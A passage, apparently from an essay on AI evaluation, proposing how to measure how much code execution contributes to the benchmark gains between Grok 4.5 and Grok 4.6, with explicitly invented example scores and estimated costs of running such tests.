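In the other, the tester would stop the models from running code. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Grok 4.5's score fell from 40% to 30% and Grok 4.6's fell from 48% to 35%. Running code would then add 10 points to Grok 4.5's score and 13 to Grok 4.6's, so it would account for 3 of the 8 points between them. InferenceEval and KernelBenchInternal can't provide this comparison because their tasks are different. The comparison would still slightly overstate the value of testing, since agents also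 run code to learn how a program works.

None of this would be very expensive. At the costs Terminal-Bench reported for version 4.0, 200 attempts at hard tasks would cost roughly $1,300 for Grok 4.5 and $2,200 for Grok 4.6. A first count might cost almost nothing, because Datacurve lets people browse agents' attempts at DeepSWE. It tested both Groks in mini-swe-agent, which has no separate verifier to confuse the results. If both models' attempts are available, with four at each of the 113 tasks, anyone could count the checks in up to 452 trajectories per model and see whether the difference grows in longer runs.
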